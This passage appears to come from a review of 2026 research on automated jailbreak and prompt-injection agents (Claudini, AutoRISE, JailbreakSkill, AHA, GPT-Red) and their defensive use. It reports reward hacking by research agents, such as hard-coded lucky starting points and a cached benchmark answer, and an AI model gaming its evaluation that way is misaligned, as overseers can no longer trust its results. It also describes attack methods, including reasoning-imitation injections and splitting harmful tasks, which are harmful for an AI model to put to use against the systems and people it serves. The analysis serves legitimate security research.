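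ADC's own results did not suggest that it would be the best base. It ranked tenth among the published methods by average loss, and its loss on Qwen was 8.62, worse than GCG's. Tuning ADC alone with Optuna lowered its loss on Qwen to 5.24 but made it worse on all four of the other models. Version 63, which combines ADC with LSGM and uses new settings, reached a loss of 0.41 on Qwen.

Human researchers could have tried this combination, since both parts were public, but testing every pair of the 33 methods would have meant writing and tuning 528 programs. Researchers who publish an attack usually compare it with only a few earlier ones. An agent can keep testing unpromising combinations for a day and a half, and this persistence probably explains a good part of Claudini's success.

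After the sixth version, the agent also tried restarting the search from new points and perturbing the suffix when progress stopped, but most of its later work was tuning. In one run on the safety classifier, at least 124 of the 189 versions changed only the numerical settings of an earlier version. Optuna could also have tuned these settings, and Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest it might have done so just as well.

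### Reward hacking and copying

About half of those 189 versions were worthless for another reason. The agent had started reward hacking, which means raising its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. This run measured progress on a single training case. From version 97, the agent tried many random starting points and wrote the one that happened to work best into the program. From version 140, it started each search from the suffix the previous one had ended with, so the computing budget no longer limited the search. The lowest loss without reward hacking was 1.188. The selected starting points reduced it to 0.602, and the chained searches reduced it to 0.028.

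The instructions that the team released forbid methods from changing the model, the test cases, the suffix length or the computing budget. Neither trick changes any of those, so a list of forbidden actions would not have caught them. A held-out test does catch them, because a starting point chosen for one test case does not help on another. Panfilov and colleagues labeled these versions reward hacking and excluded them when choosing the best methods. The main harm was wasted work, because every new version joins the pool and the agent built on the cheating versions once they had the best scores. Those versions account for 90 of the 124 tuning variants.

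Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in ordinary research tasks. They took the best of three attempts by each model at each task and classified 16 of the 252 solutions (6.3%) as exploiting the evaluation, including eight by GPT-5.5. In another experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up a program that computes a standard digital fingerprint of data. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. This raised its score by 0.62 without making the program faster.

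A low training loss from an autonomous agent therefore isn't evidence of a strong attack. The danger of being misled is greatest when there is no held-out test, for example when a company has an agent attack its own product and counts the successes.

A subtler problem is that agents can copy from one another. The released instructions point each agent to a results folder that all runs share and to the methods that other runs have written, so an agent working alongside others can take their ideas instead of finding its own. This helps if the aim is the strongest possible attack, but it undermines any comparison between agents. Panfilov and colleagues describe the runs of Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 as independent, and it is interesting that both arrived at the same algorithm only if neither could read the other's files.

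### Recombination as a lower bound

Panfilov and colleagues report seeing no fundamentally new method. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning published attacks. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a search unstuck, and one of those, iterated local search, is a standard technique from other kinds of optimisation.

Agents seem to behave much the same way outside attack research. Li and colleagues classified 44% of their 252 solutions as stacks of established techniques and, after checking by hand, only three (1.2%) as new approaches. The agents were five times as likely to exploit the evaluation as to produce a new approach. Yang and colleagues broke human-designed methods for each task into modules and found that 96.8% of the agents' methods fitted the same structure. Nearly half matched a human method exactly. The 96.8% figure is weaker evidence against novelty than it seems,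 because a method with a new component still counts as fitting if the component does the job of an existing module.

Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless call their results a lower bound on what research agents can do, because in their set-up the agent learns only from complete runs of an attack. A human researcher would try half-formed ideas, look at why a search failed and build intuition. They suggest that an agent that could do this might find something clearly new.

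This is hard to dispute as a claim about performance. Better models have come out since, and agents with a different set-up have done impressive work. *Epi* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a long-term memory and pursues several lines of research at once. The agent produced 120 record-setting results in mathematics, including 100 improved constructions and 20 numerical bounds. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents outperformed human researchers on the open AI safety problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

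It is much less clearly a lower bound on originality. A record can come from a better search with familiar tools, so neither result settles the question. The agents that Li and colleagues studied could run any small experiments they liked for two to twelve hours and still rarely produced anything new, which is evidence against Claudini's set-up being the main obstacle to originality. The agent's goal is a more likely obstacle, because Claudini's agent was told to lower a loss. Combining old methods lowered it a great deal, so the agent had little reason to risk trying an untested principle.

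None of these studies compares the agents' originality with that of human researchers. Yang and colleagues built their modules from the human methods, so the human methods all fit those modules by definition. Nobody has counted how many of the 33 published attacks would pass as new by the standard that Li and colleagues applied to agents. Many of the attacks are GCG with one part changed, so the number might be small.

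## April to August 2026: attack libraries that grow from their own failures

AutoRedTeamer and Jailbreak Foundry fill a library by importing attacks from papers. Once an attack is in the library, it stays the same. Three systems from 2026 use their failures to write better attacks. A language model looks at attempts that failed, works out what went wrong and changes what the system will use next. The systems differ mainly in what they keep:

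| System | What it keeps | When it keeps something new |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRISE | One attack program, plus the agent's notes | The edited program gets a higher score |
| JailbreakSkill | A library of written procedures | A new procedure succeeds on at least one request that had defeated the others |
| Agent Hacks Agents (AHA) | Explanations of why attacks work, with the evidence for and against | Several trials support the explanation |

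An agent can rerun a stored program or apply a stored procedure to a new request. A stored explanation could in principle be more useful, because the agent could use it to predict where an attack should work and where it should fail. All three systems are black-box, unlike Claudini, but AutoRISE and AHA use the same kind of autoresearch loop as Claudini.

### AutoRISE: a single program that the agent keeps editing

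Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, put the whole attack into one Python file. It holds the instructions for writing jailbreak prompts, the mix of techniques and the rules for choosing a target. The starting version has nine familiar techniques, such as role play and encoding. In each cycle a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, edits the file, runs it for five minutes and gets a score:

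$$S = 0.6\,(\text{success rate}) + 0.1\,(\text{diversity} + \text{novelty} + \text{categories} + \text{targets})$$

The last four terms reward prompts that differ from one another, prompts that differ from those of the previous three cycles, success across many types of harm, and success against every target model. The agent keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the old file. Either way, it records what it tried, why it expected the change to work and what happened, and it reads these notes before the next edit.

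Gautam and colleagues tested how much the freedom to write code helped the agent by running three versions of it against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique, and its success rate averaged 46% over the last 13 cycles. The second could also add techniques described in plain language, and averaged 64%. The third could rewrite anything in the file, and averaged 79%.

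The last two are closer if one compares their best cycles, 83% and 85%. The agent with full freedom was steadier, but hardly stronger at its peak. All of these figures come from the model that the agent was practising on. With full freedom, the agent wrote eight new prompt-building functions, but these were again recombinations, each fusing two or more of the nine starting techniques.

The team then ran AutoRISE on two groups of models and made a 200-prompt test set from the successful prompts in each run. Against four weaker models, such as GPT-4o, 90% of the successes came from three of the starting techniques. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques succeeded 1–2% of the time, and the agent switched to two others that produced 97% of the successes. One teaches the model a cipher through examples, and the other fills the prompt with harmless questions and answers before the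 real request.

Gautam and colleagues call these two attacks structural inventions. But the second is the same as, or very close to, many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and others published in 2024. Ciphers were also an established type of attack by then. It is also unclear whether the agent came up with the two attacks by itself. Its printed instructions mention "novel approaches listed below" for frontier models, but no list follows. If the original instructions included a list, the two attacks may have been on it.

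On five models that the agent had not practised on, the test set from the weaker group succeeded 40.0% of the time, against 23.0% for the best existing set. Much of that 17-point lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, on which the two sets scored 88% and 37%. GPT-4.1-mini is a smaller model from the same family as one in the practice group. Without it, the averages are 28.0% and 19.5%, a lead of 8.5 points.

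The test set from the stronger group shows that stored successes often fail when repeated. Every prompt in it had worked on GPT-5.4 or o4-mini at least once. When the team ran the set again, it succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini. Many of the original successes were evidently due to chance, since a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Both runs together cost $116 in model fees, more than half of it for the three models that judged the answers.

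### JailbreakSkill: from papers to 16 procedures

Wen and colleagues divide the attack into skills. Each skill is a folder with a description of one way to rewrite a request, a note on when to use it, and a short script that runs it. Agents such as Claude Code use the same format for ordinary tasks.

Skills enter the library by three routes. People write down well-known techniques directly. Where the source is a set of examples, each pairing a plain request with the jailbreak made from it, a language model infers what the pairs have in common. For papers, code repositories and web pages, the procedure is more elaborate:

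1. The system groups each paper with any code or data that it can verify as belonging to it.
2. It keeps at most 12 passages per group, of up to 5,000 characters each.
3. A language model picks out how the attack transforms a request, what setting it places the request in, and what must stay unchanged for the request to keep its meaning.
4. The model writes at most one skill from each group, leaving out names, topics and wording that belong only to the source. It keeps the original wording if the authors released a reusable template.

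A skill rewrites a request only once, so much of the original attack can be lost. For search-based attacks such as PAIR, Wen and colleagues keep only the rewriting step, if one works by itself, and drop the feedback from the target. Before adding a skill to the library, they check only that the script runs and that the rewritten request keeps its meaning. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the skill is faithful to its source. Jailbreak Foundry, by contrast, compares each program's success rate with the published one.

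*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UNIATTACK, a system that uses a language model to condense each published attack into a one-sentence "feature". The system keeps a feature only if it retains at least half of the original attack's success rate, then merges features aimed at different layers of defence, such as input filters and the model's own training, into one prompt. Wang and colleagues describe UNIATTACK as the first framework to fuse several attack strategies, although AutoRedTeamer combined attacks in March 2025.

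JailbreakSkill's starting library has 16 skills. Six disguise the wording of a request, three present it as code or a table to complete, and seven place it in a setting such as fiction, history or security work. Five skills are fixed templates, and the other 11 use a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite the request.

Wen and colleagues first tried every skill once on every request from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, against eight target models. EquaCode, which turns a request into an equation or a program, had the highest average success rate at 42.1%, but it never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with AdvBench requests. Picking the best skill for each model and benchmark after seeing the results raises the success rate to 54.0%. At least one of the 16 skills worked in 72.6% of cases.

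The team takes the 18.6-point difference as evidence that the skills complement one another. They probably do, but the comparison is between one attempt and 16. Repeating the best skill 16 times would also have covered more than 54.0%, and without knowing how much more, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from using different skills.

### Choosing which skill to try next

With a limit of ten queries per request, the order of the skills matters. JailbreakSkill ranks them with an upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard formula for balancing options that have done well against options that have had few trials. For skill $j$ and risk category $r$,

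$$\mathrm{UCB}_{j,r} = \bar{z}_{j,r} + 0.45\sqrt{\frac{\log N_r}{n_{j,r}}}$$

where $\bar{z}_{j,r}$ is the skill's average score from the judge in that category, $n_{j,r}$ is the number of times the system has tried it there, and $N_r$ is the number of attempts with all skills. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as a skill gets more trials.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the system has made 40 attempts in a category. Skill A has an average of 0.60 over 25 attempts, and skill B has 0.45 over 5:

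$$\text{A: } 0.60 + 0.45\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{25}} \approx 0.77 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.45 + 0.45\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{5}} \approx 0.84$$

The system tries B, even though A has done better so far. If B then scores 0, its average drops to 0.375 and its UCB to about 0.73, which puts it behind A. The system tries any skill with no record in the category before either of them.

Compared with a random order, the formula raised the success rate within ten queries from 63.9% to 72.0% on AdvBench and from 60.7% to 68.1% on HarmBench. It also cut the average number of queries on AdvBench by more than a quarter. As with AutoRedTeamer's memory, later requests benefit from the record of earlier ones.

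### How failures become new skills

After this first stage, the system sorts the requests it failed on by risk category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads up to five examples from each category and looks for a common cause. The target may have recognised the request and refused. The rewriting may also have changed the meaning so much that the target answered a harmless question, or made the request too confusing for the target to answer properly.

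Depending on the diagnosis, the model then does one of three things:

- **Refinement** revises one existing skill. If the rewriting had lost the meaning of the request, for example, the new version keeps more of the detail.
- **Combination** merges two skills into one.
- **Discovery** writes a new skill for a kind of failure that the library doesn't cover.

If two discoveries in a row bring no improvement, the software forces a combination or a refinement. The system tests new skills on the unsolved requests in the category and keeps those that solve at least one.

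Solving one request is a very low bar for adding a skill. Suppose a category has 30 unsolved requests and a new skill is no better than the old ones, with a 5% chance of success on each request. It would still have a 79% chance of solving at least one ($1 - 0.95^{30}$), and the system would then add it to the library.

### How much of the 17.5 points is learning?

Wen and colleagues report that skill evolution raised the average success rate on AdvBench from 56.7% to 74.2% across five target models. But the first rate was measured with a limit of ten queries per request and the second with a limit of 30, because each unsolved request got up to 20 more attempts with new skills. The extra attempts would have produced some of the gain even without any learning.

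The paper's results for the other methods give an idea of how much. The team tested them at both limits, and these are the averages for the same five models on AdvBench:

| Method | 10 queries | 30 queries | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 33.2% | 46.5% | 13.3 |
| TAP | 62.8% | 75.1% | 12.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% | 57.5% | 16.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5% | 52.5% | 26.0 |
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% | 74.2% | 17.5 |

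PAIR, TAP and ReNeLLM retain nothing between requests, but they still gained 12 to 16 points. On HarmBench, JailbreakSkill gained about 13.5 points, less than ReNeLLM's 17.8.

The best evidence that the system learned something comes from GPT-5.4. JailbreakSkill's success rate on that model rose from 13.9% to 62.5% on AdvBench, while the other four methods gained between 9 and 16 points. Twenty more tries with the old skills would be very unlikely to produce such a large gain. Without GPT-5.4, JailbreakSkill's average gain falls to 9.8 points, the smallest of the five. On HarmBench, its gain on GPT-5.4 was 14.2 points, about the same as ReNeLLM's 14.0. So the new skills made a large difference in one of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and in the other nine it's hard to see an effect beyond that of the extra queries.

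A fairer test would give the first-stage system the same 20 extra queries. It had used at most ten of its 16 skills on each request, so it could have tried the rest and then repeated the best ones.

TAP, which only searches over wordings, still comes out slightly ahead on AdvBench with 30 queries. It leads on three of the five models: GLM 5.2 (83.1% to 81.4%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (88.1% to 75.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (78.1% to 51.4%). With 520 requests, the gap on Sonnet is far too large to be chance. JailbreakSkill beats TAP on all five models on HarmBench, and its successful attacks also tend to draw more detailed answers. However, JailbreakSkill had more help, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its new skills while the other methods relied on Qwen2.5-7B, and the query limit doesn't count calls to either model.

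### Do the new skills work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues took seven of the evolved skills that had solved the most requests and tried each one once on requests that had not been used to evolve it. The average success rate was 36.2% on the models the skills came from. It was 40.6% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 25.6% on GLM 5.2, neither of which had been used in the evolution. On 55 requests from another benchmark, the averages fell to 29.1%, 35.3% and 20.3%, respectively.

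DeepSeek V4 Pro is too easy to attack to be a good test of transfer. The 16 starting skills, tried in random order, had already succeeded on 94% of AdvBench requests within ten tries. GLM 5.2 is a more informative test. On the 55 requests, one skill succeeded 70.9% of the time and two never did. An agent that moves its library to a new model would therefore have to retest the skills to find out which still work. The comparison also included none of the original 16 skills, so it shows that some evolved skills transfer, but not whether they transfer better than the published attacks they were developed from.

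### AHA: an explanation before each attack

When a stored attack fails on a new model, the tester doesn't know whether the weakness is gone or the attack just didn't suit the case. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with a system, AHA, that stores explanations. In one example, an attack asks a coding agent for six routine edits to a configuration file, which together remove a security check. Most systems would store the six messages, but AHA stores the idea that individually harmless changes can jointly disable a safeguard, along with the conditions under which this should work.

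AHA attacks the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, whereas AutoRISE and JailbreakSkill attack chat models. Mao and colleagues ran the agents with three Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The results are weak evidence of how vulnerable Claude Code and Codex are with the Anthropic and OpenAI models that most people use.

Each round of discovery goes like this:

1. The main agent picks a test case and decides whether to look for a new weakness or follow up a known one.
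2. A sub-agent writes down why an attack should work, what the target will do if that is right, and what observation would refute the explanation.
3. Another sub-agent writes an attack to test the explanation, which it may not change.
4. The attack runs in an isolated environment, and the benchmark's own judge decides whether it succeeded.
5. A third sub-agent compares the record of the run with the prediction, and labels the explanation confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.

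The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because a language model can invent a plausible explanation for any success after the fact. One of AHA's explanations is that an agent will accept a claim of ownership in place of real credentials. Evidence that the agent checks who owns the resource counts against this explanation, and an attack that succeeds for some other reason doesn't support it. A language model still reaches the verdict by reading the record, so it can make the same mistakes as any other judge.

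Every ten rounds, another sub-agent, the critic, reviews the recent work with no memory of producing it. It looks for attacks that fool the judge without doing real harm, types of harm the search has neglected, and explanations too vague to refute. Its comments go to the sub-agent that writes the next explanations.

### The promotion rule

AHA counts an explanation as a vulnerability concept, and uses it in later attacks, only if it has enough support. With $n_{\text{conf}}$ confirmations in $n_{\text{obs}}$ conclusive trials, it needs

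$$n_{\text{conf}} \ge 3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n_{\text{conf}}+1}{n_{\text{obs}}+2} \ge 0.6$$

At least one confirmation must also come from a successful attack. The added 1 and 2 pull the fraction towards one half, so a short run of good results raises it less.

An explanation with three confirmations in four trials scores $4/6 \approx 0.67$ and passes. With three in five, it scores $4/7 \approx 0.57$ and fails, although the plain fraction is exactly 0.6. One more confirmation would bring it to four in six, or $5/8 = 0.625$, and it would pass.

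This test is stricter than JailbreakSkill's, which requires one success, but an explanation that holds only half the time still has a 31% chance of passing within its first four trials.

Mao and colleagues ran AHA in 18 settings (three benchmarks, three models and two agents), which produced 117 concepts. Each run started from nothing, so the 117 include many rediscoveries of the same idea. The concepts fall into eight families. The largest, in which the attacker claims to have permission, appeared in 15 of the 18 settings. Others include splitting a harmful task into harmless steps, stating a benign purpose for the request and faking a sign of trust. These are mostly familiar types of attack, though the details of how they work on a particular agent may be new.

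### AHA on held-out cases

For the final test, the team froze the concepts. AHA picked one concept for each held-out case, wrote one attack from it, and got no second try. They compared it with five other systems, including adapted versions of AutoRISE and AutoDAN-Turbo, which also had one try per case. AutoRISE was the best of these on average. The team also ran the attacks that the benchmarks' creators had published with them. The table averages over the three models and two agents:

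| Benchmark | AHA | AutoRISE | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard (harmful requests over several messages) | 76.1% | 54.1% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn (prompt injection) | 22.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| DTap (both kinds) | 42.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Average | 47.0% | 32.8% | 37.0% |

Mao and colleagues emphasise AHA's 14.2-point lead over AutoRISE. But AHA's lead over the published attacks, which needed no search, is ten points. Those attacks beat all five of the other systems on average and matched AHA on DTap. They had an advantage, though, because they were written for these particular cases, while AHA had to adapt a general idea to a case it had never seen.

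The choice of model also favoured AHA. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while four of the five rival systems used Qwen-3.7-Max to search for attacks. When AHA ran on Qwen against DeepSeek V4 Pro, its success rate on AgentHazard fell from 85.6% to 70.0%, equal to the best of those four. It led by only one point on DTap, but by more than ten on AgentDyn. The fairest of the five comparisons is with AutoRISE, which could use the same strong models as AHA, and AHA clearly beat it.

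The concepts transferred well between models. On AgentHazard, concepts from another model succeeded 88% as often as the target model's own. The concepts transferred less reliably between benchmarks, and those from DTap succeeded only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn.

Mao and colleagues also had AHA build individual attacks from two linked concepts. Compared with choosing from the full set of single concepts, this raised the success rate by 4.4 points on AgentHazard and 6.1 on DTap, but lowered it by 7.1 on AgentDyn. None of these differences is much larger than one standard error, so the experiment doesn't establish that combining concepts helps.

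### Success during discovery is a poor guide

The team removed parts of AHA one at a time to see which mattered. On AgentHazard, with MiniMax-M2.7 running in Claude Code, removing the critic lowered the success rate only slightly during discovery, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered it from 75.6% to 57.8% on held-out cases. Without the critic, the agent still found attacks that worked during discovery, but what it kept was less useful on new cases.

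That was the largest drop of the 18 settings. The average drop was 5.8 points, and in three settings the held-out rate rose without the critic. Removing the check on whether an attack succeeded for the predicted reason caused a larger and more consistent drop, averaging 13.4 points. Promoting a concept after a single success, instead of waiting for repeated confirmation, caused a drop of only about 4 points. The main benefit therefore seems to come from testing the explanation, and the exact threshold for promotion seems to matter less.

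In the same study, AutoRISE's success rate across all settings averaged 49% in discovery and 33% on held-out cases. In one setting, its best program succeeded in 100% of attempts during discovery and in 58.9% of held-out cases. All 18 of AutoRISE's discovery rates are multiples of one eighth, so the 100% was probably eight successes out of eight. A program with a true rate of 70% would do this about 6% of the time, and the agent picks the best of several programs, which makes a lucky score more likely.

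A team that measured only discovery would have concluded that AHA's critic added a point and a half, and might well have removed it to save money. The same doubt applies to some of the main results for the other two systems. JailbreakSkill's 74.2% comes from the requests it used to develop its new skills. AutoRISE's comparison of 46%, 64% and 79% comes from the model the agent was practising on, so it is still untested whether the freedom to write code produces attacks that work better on other models.

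## July to November 2026: the same tools used for defence

Developers can also use attack agents to defend their own AI systems. They can test a defence before relying on it, train a model to resist the attacks an agent produces, or find out what made an attack possible and fix the cause. By November 2026 researchers had tried all three uses, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

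### Surviving an agent as the minimum bar

Panfilov and colleagues, whose agent rewrote published attack algorithms, argue that any new defence should at least withstand such an agent. If it can't, they write, "its robustness claims are not credible". A team proposing a defence would give an agent the defended model, a library of known attacks and a computing budget, and report how often the agent's best attack succeeded on held-out cases.

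This would automate adaptive attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to break most of the 12 defences they examined, but they had to choose and tune each attack themselves. That takes expertise, and a team publishing a defence has little reason to work hard at breaking it.

Claudini's own results give the proposal only limited support. The agent's attacks beat the best published ones on two defended models, but the published attacks had already succeeded in 82% and 47.5% of cases, so both defences had clearly failed before the agent was used. The proposal would matter most for a defence that passes the usual tests but fails against an agent's search.

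In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested published defences against prompt injection with five fixed attacks. They also tested the defences with a search from Nasr and colleagues' work, in which a language model rewrites the most promising injections over 31 generations.

| Model | Defence | Fixed attacks (average) | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
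| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |

Measured with the fixed attacks, Meta-SecAlign removes 94% of the successes. The search hijacked the defended model on five of 40 tasks and the undefended one on seven, a difference that could easily be chance. The two columns don't cover the same tasks, though. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the team picked the 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them against another unprotected model, so the search started with tasks already known to be vulnerable.

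### Cost, access and the limits of one tester

One objection to the minimum bar is cost. The search makes up to 248 attempts per task, so 40 tasks can take almost 10,000 runs of the target agent for each defence. He and colleagues used a small attacker model with 4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that a larger budget might break more. Small samples also limit what a good result can mean. If a defence survives all 40 tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as

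$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. Claudini's runs were fairly cheap, but most of that work was on models with 7 billion parameters, and the bill grows with the size of the target.

Access is a harder problem because Claudini's algorithms are white-box. Even a developer can't use them directly on an agent that calls tools, since gradients don't pass through a web search or a file system. For this reason, He et al. tested only with attacks that need no gradients. AutoRISE and AHA are black-box, so a version of the bar could use similar agents, but Panfilov et al.'s evidence comes from white-box algorithms.

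The most serious objection is that withstanding one agent's attacks proves little about a system's security. He and colleagues ran a second search, TAP, on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with some built-in protection. TAP hijacked the model on 20 of the 40 tasks, while the genetic search hijacked it on 37. A tester using only TAP would have missed nearly half of the tasks on which the model was vulnerable.

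Human testing isn't conclusive either. In Nasr and colleagues' work, people in a red-teaming competition did better as a group than the automated search. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that it used an automated attack to get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. The classifiers had previously withstood over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one complete break. The institute's attack was black-box, and its only feedback was whether an input had been blocked.

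The proposal still makes sense as a minimum, because a working attack proves that a defence can fail, however the attack was found. But a failed search shows only that one agent found nothing within its budget, so a team testing its own defence could pass by choosing a weak agent or stopping early. A meaningful standard would have to specify the agent, the library and the budget, and become stricter as agents improve, much as self-updating benchmarks add new attacks.

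### GPT-Red: an attacker trained by self-play

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained to write attacks, mainly prompt injections. It learned by attacking other models and not by reading papers. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the training method as self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders improve by competing. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes and adjusts it to produce more of them. Each round works roughly like this:

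1. The system picks a defender and an ordinary task for it, along with one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email or a web page.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to a stranger. It tries out drafts on the defender, reads the responses and revises.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject it if it changes anything that a real attacker couldn't.
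4. The defender does its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.

OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. To get enough practice tasks, the team converted the ones it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, including browsing, coding and working with email.

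Competing against a single defender didn't work well, because the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, each robust in different ways, it had to look for each one's weaknesses. The team checked this by training an attacker against nine fixed models and replaying the attacks it found for one model on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had evidently learned more than one kind of attack.

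GPT-Red's best-known discovery is an attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target mistakes planted instructions for conclusions it has already reached. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, and that another group found it independently. Closely related attacks exist, such as those that imitate the markers separating one speaker's turn from another's, but this one has a better claim to being a new principle than most of what the literature-mining agents produced. GPT-Red is still not independent of the literature, because GPT-5.5 presumably learned much of it in training.

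OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public red-teaming contest. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and humans in 13%. This probably overstates GPT-Red's advantage over people as a group, because Wallace and colleagues describe the human figure as an average success rate, and hundreds of people who each succeed 13% of the time could between them break most of the scenarios. They also warn that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

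OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which takes orders and sets prices over the messaging service Slack. In a trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

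OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. The results range from nearly perfect to mediocre, depending on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeed |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Under 4% succeed |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | 4.1% succeed (94.8% on GPT-5.1) |
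| Human attacks from the contest | None succeed |
| Strongest attacks, datasets and task types left out of training | 11% to just under 50% succeed |

The last row shows the hardest test. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The team also held out one dataset from each area and left out coding agents altogether. Wallace and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to errors in the labels or the scoring, but a model that resists only a little over half of the attacks in one of these tests is far from secure.

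The other rows mostly measure how well GPT-5.6 resists the attacker that trained it. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks rather than just replay old ones, but GPT-5.6 had already been trained against GPT-Red's usual methods. The human attacks didn't come from GPT-Red, but they were a fixed set from 2025, written against older models. The minimum bar would require a strong search that GPT-5.6 hadn't trained against, and none of the tests that Wallace and colleagues report used one.

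It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also contributed to the models in between, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect better, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of one model against three attackers: a fixed model instructed to attack, a fixed model that could also test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The copy trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

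OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for excessive refusals, but its announcement gives no figures for either. GPT-Red had less practice with ordinary jailbreaks, attacks spread over several turns, and attacks hidden in images, so the results mainly cover prompt injection in text.

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company considers it too dangerous to give anyone else access. OpenAI's own explanation is milder. It says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that malicious users can't get the skills it trained into the model. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests and developers of other models can't use GPT-Red to check their own defences.

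They have a partial substitute in GPT-5.5. In a test on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 with the same tools as GPT-Red did about as well on the easy tasks but got stuck on the harder ones.

### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

OpenAI's approach assumes that a good attacker produces good training data. He et al. tested this assumption in November 2026 and found that it can fail.

The researchers used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt injections. Each tool attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of injections and tested both copies on 40 new tasks, using three attacks that neither copy had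 seen.

After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. Its worst result across the three attacks was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy recorded actions from clean runs. They also tried a third attack tool, their own, which is part of a system called PIPETTE. The table gives the worst result in each case.

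| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but the evidence is less conclusive than that suggests. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so three of the four differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two tasks. On Llama the collections were also nearly the same size, with 1,671 and 1,783 injections. The finding depends mostly on the first row, where the models failed on 11 and 19 tasks. If the two results are treated as separate samples, that gap is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

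The comparison is also between training on a larger collection and training on a smaller one, so it doesn't show that either model was worse than it would have been without training. Zorz's report could be misread that way because it describes agents retrained on the larger collection as "easier to hijack".

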